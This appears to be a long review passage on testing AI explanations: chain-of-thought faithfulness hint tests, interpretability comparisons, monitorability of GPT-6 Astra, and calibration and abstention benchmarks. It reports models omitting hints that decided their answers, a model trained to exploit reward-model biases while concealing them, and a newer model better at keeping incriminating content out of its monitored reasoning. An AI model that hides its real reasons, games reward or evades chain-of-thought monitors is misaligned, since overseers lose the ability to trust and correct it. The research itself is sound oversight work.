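He also judged the same cases with a second procedure, which counted any phrase such as "expert believes" as an acknowledgment and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. He asked Claude Sonnet 4 and the panel the stricter question of whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A chain of thought that mentions the professor's view but presents the chemistry as decisive could therefore pass the phrase search and fail with Claude Sonnet 4.

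| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags on the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this from the answer key without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

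(Young left out the sixth hint, which always put the target answer first, because it changed only 186 answers and contained no text for a phrase search to find.)

The professor's opinion is the second least acknowledged hint under one method and the most acknowledged under the other. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh among the models, at 68.3%, to first, at 98.9%. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human judgments, so his data don't show which method readers would agree with.

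The wording of the hint also affects the results. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, compared with the earlier 39%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. METR reports that in Anthropic's system card, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 60% of hints that appealed to an expert and none that revealed a grading program, but that such figures were sensitive to small changes in presentation. A hint test can show that models leave out influences on their answers, but a rate of 25% or 75% is specific to the model, hints and judge used, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a bank's chatbot.

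The final answer a user sees may be less complete than the chain of thought. A rough keyword count found signs that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it may also reflect the prompts, which asked for a choice among four options and so left little room to mention the hint. Either way, a bank that kept the reasoning and sent applicants only the final answer would often withhold the part that mentioned the real influence.

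*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the test is too strict because it treats any failure to mention the hint as a false account. A model's internal computation may not translate neatly into written steps, so some omissions are unavoidable. Phillips and colleagues cite a definition of faithfulness that compares it to a witness's promise to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". The hint test checks for the whole truth, so a chain of thought can fail it without containing a false sentence. The objection is fair for minor influences, but the test keeps only cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option. Apart from chance switches, the omitted hint is therefore what decided between the two answers. Similarly, a loan refusal letter that lists an applicant's debts but omits the ZIP code that decided the outcome misleads the applicant,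 even if the debts are real.

### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that hint tests and similar tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. These tests change a model's input and compare its outputs without examining the computation that produced the answer. A model could produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes and still be consistent.

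A related test alters the chain of thought itself. For example, a model asked to calculate 3! writes that 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. The tester changes the 6 to an 8 and asks for the final answer. If the model still answers 6, the test counts its written reasoning as unfaithful because the model ignored it. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that this assumes the model needed the reasoning. A model that can answer such an easy question directly will ignore the error, even if the original text was accurate.

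"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" compares several of these tests on 11 language models and five tasks. The tests often gave different results for the same model and data. The paper also proposes a measure called CC-SHAP, which uses Shapley values to estimate how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then scores how well the two sets of contributions match. If ZIP code drove a model's refusal of an applicant and her debt figures drove its explanation, the score would be low. But CC-SHAP doesn't check what the explanation claims. If ZIP code drove both the refusal and an explanation that cited her debts, the score could be high even though the explanation was false.

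Parcalabescu and Frank concede that CC-SHAP also measures only self-consistency, though they think it comes a step closer to the model's workings. They also accept that self-consistency is necessary for accuracy but not sufficient. Hint tests are therefore still useful. If the answers switch far more often than chance allows when a hint is added, the tester has shown by experiment that the hint affects them, without any theory of the model's interior. A chain of thought that then omits the hint has left out a known cause. The objection is much stronger when a model passes, because a model that mentions the professor's opinion may be repeating part of the prompt without reporting what changed its answer.

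The researchers also object to the hint test because a model shouldn't be expected to mention a cue it doesn't recognize. This might justify the omission, but the explanation is still inaccurate. People who misreport their own reasons are usually sincere, and an inaccurate explanation from a bank's model is no more useful to an applicant if the model didn't recognize what influenced its decision.

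Consistency is still the usual standard. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) scores explanations in two ways. In the first, the researchers edit an explanation to support a different answer, give it to the model in a new session, and call the original explanation faithful if the model adopts the new answer. This shows that the model follows explanations it is given, but the model could do so even if the original explanation had played no part in its original answer. The second method averages three scores and labels the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful, so about a quarter will pass regardless of quality.

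### Comparing a model's account with its internals

Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that judging a self-explanation requires looking inside the model. The clearest attempt to do this is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method children learn at school.

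Inside the model, they instead found two pathways. One estimated the size of the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a result near 92. The other worked out the last digit from a memorized fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the pathways gave 95. The school method described in the model's reply would also have given the right answer, but the reply was incorrect as an explanation of how the model added the numbers. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, carrying the one likewise accounted for at most part of how two other language models add.

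Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to add and to explain addition by different processes. Training shapes whatever internal pathways produce correct sums, while the model's explanations imitate those that people wrote in the training text. If so, a loan model trained on thousands of refusal letters might well cite debt as the reason for a refusal because those letters usually do.

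To see these pathways, the team built a replacement model, which imitates part of the original using 30 million features much like those of a sparse autoencoder. They traced which features affected which others on the way to the answer, removed the minor connections, and drew the rest as a graph. Because the graph describes the replacement, they tested it by intervening in the original. For example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model fills in the publication year of an academic citation. The citation's volume number ended in 6, the journal was founded just after a year ending in 9, and the model gave the year as 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the year changed to 1998, as they expected from the graph.

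The model's account agreed with its internals in some other cases but not in all:

| Task | The model's written account | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| A math problem that involves √64 | √64 is 8 | It worked out 8 whatever answer the user suggested |
| A harder problem, with an answer suggested by the user | A calculation that arrives at the suggested answer | It worked backward from the suggestion |
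| What to ask a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain | Her symptoms suggest preeclampsia, so ask about her vision | Features for preeclampsia were active, and suppressing them changed the question |

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the research, adds that when the model was given the harder problem without a suggested answer, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although the graph showed that it had guessed.

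Some comparisons were inconclusive. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model proposed asking about chest pain and gave a sensible medical rationale. The graph contained features for heart failure and for acute coronary disease, but Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had weighed these diagnoses against each other, as a doctor would.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers, and had penalized for mentioning those biases. One bias was a preference for poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for these biases active in all 100 conversations they checked. Suppressing the features cut the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%. This is good evidence that internal analysis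 can detect a reason the model does not give. The search was easier because they knew which biases to look for, which an auditor at a bank might not know.

The method has serious limits, most of which its inventors acknowledge. It gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published those successes. Even in these cases, the graphs capture a small part of what happens in the model. The replacement model leaves a remainder that nobody can interpret. It also copies, without explaining, the original's attention patterns, which determine where in the text the model draws information from. The team could therefore show that the model worked backward from a suggested answer, but not why it used the suggestion. The addition example is convincing because the task is tiny and the two methods of adding are easy to tell apart. Tracing a loan decision based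 on ten pages of documents would be much harder.

In a less detailed study that compares two small Pythia models, Chen, Plaat and van Stein took features that were active while each model solved math problems with a chain of thought, and inserted them into runs without one. This made the answer significantly more likely in the model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million. The chain of thought therefore seems to influence the larger model's answers, although the experiment doesn't test whether the individual written steps are true.

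### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

METR thinks researchers have set the wrong standard. It compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad, which a model uses for tasks too long or complicated to do without one. A scratchpad can omit a lot and still show what its owner was working on. If a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, the important steps should appear in the chain of thought, and a reader may be able to detect them even if the text is incomplete.

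To test this, METR repeated Anthropic's experiment with 131 hints of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer outright, while others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. METR measured each hint's difficulty by telling the model to decode it without reasoning first. METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with math problems that had whole-number answers, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so that a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

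METR also used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the chain of thought to acknowledge the hint, while the relaxed one also accepts a chain of thought that shows every major step of reasoning. In METR's example, the hint is that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. If the model claims it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7, it fails the strict test because it lies about its source, but passes the relaxed one because it shows its arithmetic.

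The models were unreliable by the strict definition, even on complex hints. METR found only three plausible failures by the relaxed definition in 21,272 runs where the models could not have decoded the hint without writing out their reasoning. It then asked OpenAI's o3 to read the reasoning without seeing the hint and decide whether the model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and 96.2% of those that did not.

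These figures are impressive, but the second would be a problem if models rarely used hints. Suppose a model used a hint in 100 of 10,000 answers. The detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so roughly four in five alarms would be false. METR acknowledges that its error rates may be too high for some purposes and that the setup was artificial. It had to instruct the models to use the hints because they usually ignored them. The runs with and without hints also came from different kinds of prompt, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

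More importantly, METR acknowledges that a chain of thought may reveal nothing when the behavior needs no written reasoning, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a résumé. The lender faces this problem because a model can respond to a ZIP code as easily as to a professor's opinion, without mentioning it. METR's favorable results are useful for detecting long, complicated plans, but they offer little to an applicant who suspects discrimination. The detector also caught about 99% of cases with the easiest hints, but those models had obtained the answer to a problem they could not solve, which probably left obvious gaps in their reasoning, whereas a loan refusal that cites debt has no such gap.

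According to METR, every test in this area is difficult because researchers can rarely establish a model's true reasoning, and they can do so easily only in situations where reading the chain of thought is least useful.

### GPT-6 Astra and the decline in monitorability

Developers now report a related property, monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a model's behavior from its reasoning. Monitorability differs from accuracy. For example, Young describes research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors.

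OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor. OpenAI found Astra better able to control its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports significantly lower scores across most output lengths.

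OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection. It also reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in other evaluations, and says it saw no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. These findings do not measure how often Astra gives a false reason for an ordinary answer. But a hint test depends on the model writing down influences that reflect badly on it, such as an answer key obtained without permission, and OpenAI reports that Astra does less of this, so the rates that METR and Young measured on earlier models are a poor guide to Astra. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought.

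The text may also become a smaller part of the reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can repeat internal processing before the model writes anything. The safety experts it interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque to people, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. With a model that opaque, a tester could still add a hint and see the answer change, but would have only the model's later justification to compare it with. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

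## Tests of whether a system knows its limits

Phillips and colleagues left the Knowledge Limits principle out of their review of ways to evaluate explainable AI because they knew of little work on it. Knowledge limits are in one respect easier to test than explanation accuracy, because an expert can check whether a bird was a cardinal, and so whether the model should have answered. But a test on blurred photographs of birds, which are within a bird classifier's domain, gives little evidence of how the classifier will handle an apple, which is outside it.

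### Declining when confidence is low

A system that may abstain gives up coverage in exchange for fewer errors:

*coverage = inputs answered / all inputs*

*selective error = wrong answers given / inputs answered*

Suppose a classifier names the species in 100 bird pictures and gets 20 wrong. Its developers set a confidence threshold so that it declines its 30 least confident answers, 15 of which would have been wrong. Coverage falls to 70%, and error falls from 20% to about 7% (5 in 70), but users lose 15 correct answers. The developers can repeat the calculation at every threshold to see how much coverage they would lose for each reduction in error.

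Now someone submits 20 pictures of apples. The classifier labels them all as birds with 95% confidence, and the threshold stops none of them.

| | Declined | Answered | Wrong answers | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 birds, no threshold | 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 100 birds, with threshold | 30 | 70 | 5 | 7% |
| 20 apples, with threshold | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Birds and apples, with threshold | 30 | 90 | 25 | 28% |

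With the apples included, the error is higher than it was on birds before the developers added the threshold, but a test on birds alone would still give an error of 7%. A threshold above 95% would reject the apples, but also every bird that the classifier recognizes with confidence below the threshold.

### Whether the confidence is right

Calibration is the agreement between a system's confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

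*ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|*

Suppose the bird classifier's confidence averages 90% on the 70 answers above its threshold and 60% on the 30 below. The classifier is right on 65 of the 70 (93%) and 15 of the 30 (50%), so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.029 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.05. If the 20 apples join the upper group, the ECE rises to 0.17. A good ECE therefore applies only to inputs like those in the test. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research in which language models were less well calibrated on tasks unlike their training data.

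A low ECE can also be useless. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can achieve an ECE of zero by always stating its overall accuracy. A bird classifier that reported 80% confidence for every picture would be perfectly calibrated on the original 100, but no threshold could separate its good answers from its bad ones. Researchers therefore use two further measures. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

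*Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where outcome is 1 if right and 0 if wrong*

The classifier that always reports 80% would score 0.16, while one that always reports 100% and is always right would score 0. AUROC measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

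All these measures need outcomes, which are not always available. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can check its confidence in repayment only for the applicants it approved.

### Detecting input from outside the domain

For apples, the relevant figures are:

*detection rate = out-of-domain inputs declined / all out-of-domain inputs*

*false alarm rate = in-domain inputs declined as out of domain / all in-domain inputs*

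The confidence threshold in the example has a detection rate of zero because the classifier can only choose among birds. Developers can add a separate detector. For example, it could measure how far the classifier's internal activations for a picture are from those for the training pictures, and reject the picture if the distance is too great. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that rejected every picture would catch every apple but also reject every bird.

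The detection rate also depends on which out-of-scope inputs the tester chooses. A detector that rejects every apple may accept a bat, a plastic decoy or a bird species missing from its training data. Nobody can draw a fair sample of all out-of-scope inputs, though a tester can draw one of the birds that users photograph.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way to turn a model's scores into a list of possible answers with a guaranteed success rate. To use it, the bird classifier's developers might set aside 99 labeled pictures that it did not train on. For each one, they calculate 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true species, and they sort the 99 results from smallest to largest. For a 90% guarantee, they take the 90th result as the cutoff. When a new picture arrives, the system calculates the same score for every species and lists those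 at or below the cutoff. With *n* pictures set aside and a permitted failure rate of α, the cutoff is the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is:

*probability that the list contains the true species ≥ 1 − α*

This holds even for a bad model, though its lists will be long. But it requires exchangeability, meaning that the new picture and the 99 earlier ones were equally likely to arrive in any order, as they would be if all were drawn at random from the same source. The new picture's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

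Apples violate this assumption. If the classifier calls an apple a cardinal with 95% confidence, "cardinal" gets a score of only 0.05, so the list may well contain only that species and look like an especially confident answer. Developers can use the same ranking method to limit an outlier detector's false alarms to, say, 5% of genuine birds, but the method doesn't guarantee any limit on how many apples the detector misses.

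Even for birds, a system can meet a 90% guarantee for its lists and still get more than 10% of its answers wrong. This can happen if it answers only when its list has one species. If 50 of 100 pictures get one-species lists and 10 of those are wrong, while the other 50 get longer lists that all contain the right species, then 90 of the 100 lists are right, but 10 of the 50 answers, or 20%, are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) applies conformal methods to chatbots' decisions to abstain, where exchangeability is harder to maintain because people keep asking new kinds of question.

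### Confidence that language models state

The simplest way to get a language model's confidence is to ask for it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times and requesting an answer and a probability. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. With four options, guessing at random with 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

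The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as self-knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.173, better than the guesser, by claiming total certainty about every answer. The study's one human participant got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105, nearly matching the best models. Reporting 70.5% confidence in every answer would have given this person a score of 0.208, so they must have been good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. However, the participant had internet access, and people who look something up usually know whether they found it.

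*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that search for answers, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an average confidence score of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its scores fell between 90% and 100%, so rejecting answers scored below 90% would stop almost none of its errors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and only mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

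Models are far more overconfident about research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. They later excluded 13, mostly because somebody had already solved them or the statement was defective. The model's average probability for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

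The model's ranking was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use these estimates to decide which conjecture to try first, but not to predict whether the attempt would succeed. The ranking is also uncertain, because five of the nine successes belong to two groups of linked problems, which leaves at most six separate results. In addition, the model never had to rate a problem it considered hopeless.

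People show a similar pattern. Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that most people, including experts, are poor at estimating their own ability. But in a study of face perception, people's estimates changed with the difficulty of the task, even though they were unreliable. Eyewitnesses' confidence also predicts their accuracy if investigators ask about it soon enough and questioning has not contaminated the memory.

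### Questions without an answer

Recognizing that an answer is doubtful helps little if the system gives it anyway. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, ask about events after the model's training, depend on personal opinion, or have no known answer. For some math and science datasets, the researchers made questions unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question.

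Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each response as an abstention or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall (the detection rate), the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained. A model could get perfect recall by never answering, but Kirichenko and colleagues also checked precision and found few needless abstentions.

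Abstention recall ranged from almost perfect on one dataset of unknown facts to almost zero on a medical one. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Training for reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average for two models compared with the versions they were based on. Both reasoning models often invented information that was missing from the questions. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but did not improve abstention, and sometimes reduced it.

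These models are now old, but the effect has not disappeared. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found a larger gap between answering and abstaining than in their counterparts without reasoning training. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

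On ConfidenceBench, by contrast, more reasoning seems to help, since GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting (and 0.121 at high). Both findings can hold, because a model can get better at estimating its chances of being right and still answer when it shouldn't. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that such models recognize internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. If so, the models already detect their limits, and developers mainly need to train them to act on that knowledge.

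Explicitly inviting a system to abstain helps it do so when it should. Kirichenko and colleagues improved recall with a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, that described when not to answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested Claude models on scientific tasks, sometimes without the data needed to solve them. With no option to abstain, Claude Opus 5.5 still gave the expected answer in 85% of the runs without data, which suggests that it was relying on prior knowledge or elimination. When offered the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", it chose that in 59% of such runs and never when the data were intact. It still gave the expected answer in 37% of the runs without data, and ordinary scoring would count those answers as correct.

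### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of this behavior on how developers test models. They start with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model has little to learn from when such a fact appears only once. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know", and later training could teach it to do so.

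Most benchmarks discourage abstaining because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored this way and the tenth gave only partial credit for uncertain answers.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target, *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For a model with probability *p* of being right:

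*expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)*

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the stated target.

| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The paper gives the penalty for a 75% confidence target as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence. A later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), calls tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations. It recommends adapting established benchmarks to this form because specialized hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

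One experiment suggests what policy a model follows without such instructions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B could abstain on any of 1,000 questions, and it answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. By the formula above, this is the best policy if a wrong answer loses only 0.63 points. The policy might suit a quiz, but not a question about a dog's medication, where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

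The incentive argument proves what a test-taker's best strategy is, but it doesn't show how much of any model's overconfidence comes from benchmarks. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, and a developer can penalize wrong answers in its own training, whatever public leaderboards reward.

There is also a prominent benchmark that already penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) asks 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it, awards 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100. At its launch in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero. By September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. The published scores and accuracy figures make it possible to work out how often a model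 answered wrongly and how often it declined:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |

The newer model answered more questions correctly, which accounts for most of the fall in wrong answers. When it did not give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5 (the rows may come from different versions of the benchmark). Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can achieve such a rate by declining almost every question it would otherwise get wrong, so the rate needs to be reported with accuracy, just as selective error does with coverage.

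### What a general-purpose model is designed for

NIST's principle is that a system should operate only under "conditions for which it was designed". A bird classifier is designed for a list of species, so a picture of an apple falls outside those conditions. A general-purpose language model has no such list. Its developers intend it to handle poetry, tax questions, programming and requests that nobody anticipated, so it is hard to name a text that it wasn't designed for.

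Comparing a question with the training data does not show whether it is within a system's limits. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training text and which some models get wrong. Yet it is ordinary English on a familiar subject, and a model that declined everything unfamiliar would be much less useful. AbstentionBench avoids this problem because its categories depend on whether a question has a definite answer, not on whether the model's designers foresaw it. But a question that omits a dog's weight is itself incomplete, and a human vet couldn't answer it either.

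Phillips and colleagues offer a better starting point in their longer description of the principle, which covers cases where a system was not designed "or approved" to operate. A bank can approve a chatbot for questions about its own accounts and loans, even if the underlying model can also discuss prednisone. Testers can then write questions outside that scope and measure a detection rate and a false alarm rate. Some questions should be close to the boundary, such as a request for tax advice about a loan. The results would apply to the bank's chatbot, not to the model in general. They also would not show whether the bank chose a sensible scope, since a company could approve every topic and leave no out-of-domain questions to detect.

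### Whether the principle concerns explanation

Knowledge limits may not belong in a list of principles for explainable AI. Phillips and colleagues describe the last three of their four principles as properties of explanations, but the fourth, knowledge limits, is about when a system operates. A bird classifier that returned a blank screen for every image of an apple would satisfy the wording of this principle without explaining anything. They also say in their introduction that the principles do not pertain to a system's use during deployment, although that is when someone would submit such an image. In their conclusion, they rephrase the fourth principle to say that the system "expresses its knowledge limits", which is closer to explanation but a different requirement.

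*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* includes knowledge limits because the other principles assume that a system is working within its scope. If a bird classifier labeled an apple a cardinal, its explanation would be worthless, however clear and accurate. The report also cites the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, which lists using a model beyond its limits as one of two main sources of risk, and argues that explaining those limits can reassure users.

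Commenters on the draft approached a system's limits differently. The Future of Life Institute expected the system to communicate something about its limits beyond a bare probability. PwC proposed building the limits into the surrounding procedure, which treats them as a matter of safe operation, as NIST's risk framework later did.

*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent, supports the case for inclusion. It calls calibration "a form of introspective self-description", because a model that states its confidence is describing its own expected behavior. But stated confidence indicates how likely an answer is to be right, not what produced it. The lender's model that decides by ZIP code could be perfectly calibrated about who will repay, even if every refusal letter wrongly gives debt as the reason.

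When a system gives a reason for declining, the principle is clearly about explanation. "The image quality is too low" is a claim about why the classifier did not name a species, and it can be false. A tester can check it by submitting a sharper photograph of the same bird. If the classifier still declines, the blur was probably not the only reason. In ConfidenceBench, most refusals on questions about the wording of books cited copyright, so counting them as admissions of ignorance would have been a mistake.

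## How explanations are used and checked in practice

Organizations use explanations mainly to check their own models. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organizations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* to find out who reads explanations and why. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and Fiddler Labs, which makes such tools, led those interviews. The other 30 or so came from about 20 companies, universities and nonprofits, mostly members of the Partnership on AI, which promotes good practice in the field. Organizations less interested in explainability were probably doing less with it.

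The engineers who had built the model were the most common readers of its explanations. At one company that analyzes drivers' facial expressions, engineers noticed that a detector of raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. Even an imperfect explanation is useful here, since engineers can test the model to check whether it relies on the mouth.

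People affected by a model's decisions rarely saw an explanation. Some methods were too slow, some suggested changes that nobody could make, and some risked revealing private data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation took too long, and when the insurer let it finish, it often returned the same unusual customers for every driver.

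Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses of explanations and the criterion each organization applied. In three, including one for loan officers, the criterion was completeness, which requires the feature scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. Only one, a smile detector, was checked with a measure of faithfulness. Completeness is a weak check because an explanation can meet it while crediting the wrong feature. If an applicant scores 40 points below the baseline solely because of her ZIP code, an explanation that attributes all 40 points to her debts is still complete.

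Most organizations treated experts' judgment as the standard of correctness. At banks that used one company's credit-risk explanations, analysts reviewed Shapley values before launch to check that the model relied on the same features as a person would. This review could catch a model whose Shapley values showed that it relied on ZIP code, but not an explanation that falsely cited a plausible factor such as debt. The company also found that LIME gave results that did not match human intuition. LIME's random sampling is one sound reason to distrust it, but a company that chooses a method because its results look sensible will tend to choose one that gives plausible explanations, whether or not they are accurate.

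Recent evidence from organizations is more limited. *One inventory, one lifecycle*, published by Moody's, which advises banks on risk, reports research with Risk.net in which 67% of investment banks, 58% of retail banks and 52% of commercial banks called their model governance mature. "Mature" meant having a central inventory of models, risk tiers, independent validation and oversight. A bank could meet this definition without testing any explanations. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June 2026 that examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending. According to its anonymous sources, the examiners also asked about vendors, client data, human oversight and "kill switches".

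### How researchers validate their own methods

Researchers who invent explanation methods often provide little evidence that the methods work. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced a method at major AI conferences over seven years. One in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked right, and one in five tested the method with users. Anecdotes are especially weak evidence because a saliency map can look right when it only traces an object's edges.

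A later review found a much lower rate of user testing. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the research database Scopus and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The team read these and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 had tested an explanation with people, which is 0.7% of all the papers found.

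That percentage is probably too low. The search terms did not include "user study", a common name for human testing, so a paper that used only that phrase would count as untested. The total also includes papers that mention explainable AI in their abstracts but don't propose a method. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would leave the figure at 7%. For papers that introduce a method at a major conference, the earlier estimate of one in five is more useful. Still, 109 of the 237 papers, a striking 46%, used the language of human testing without doing any.

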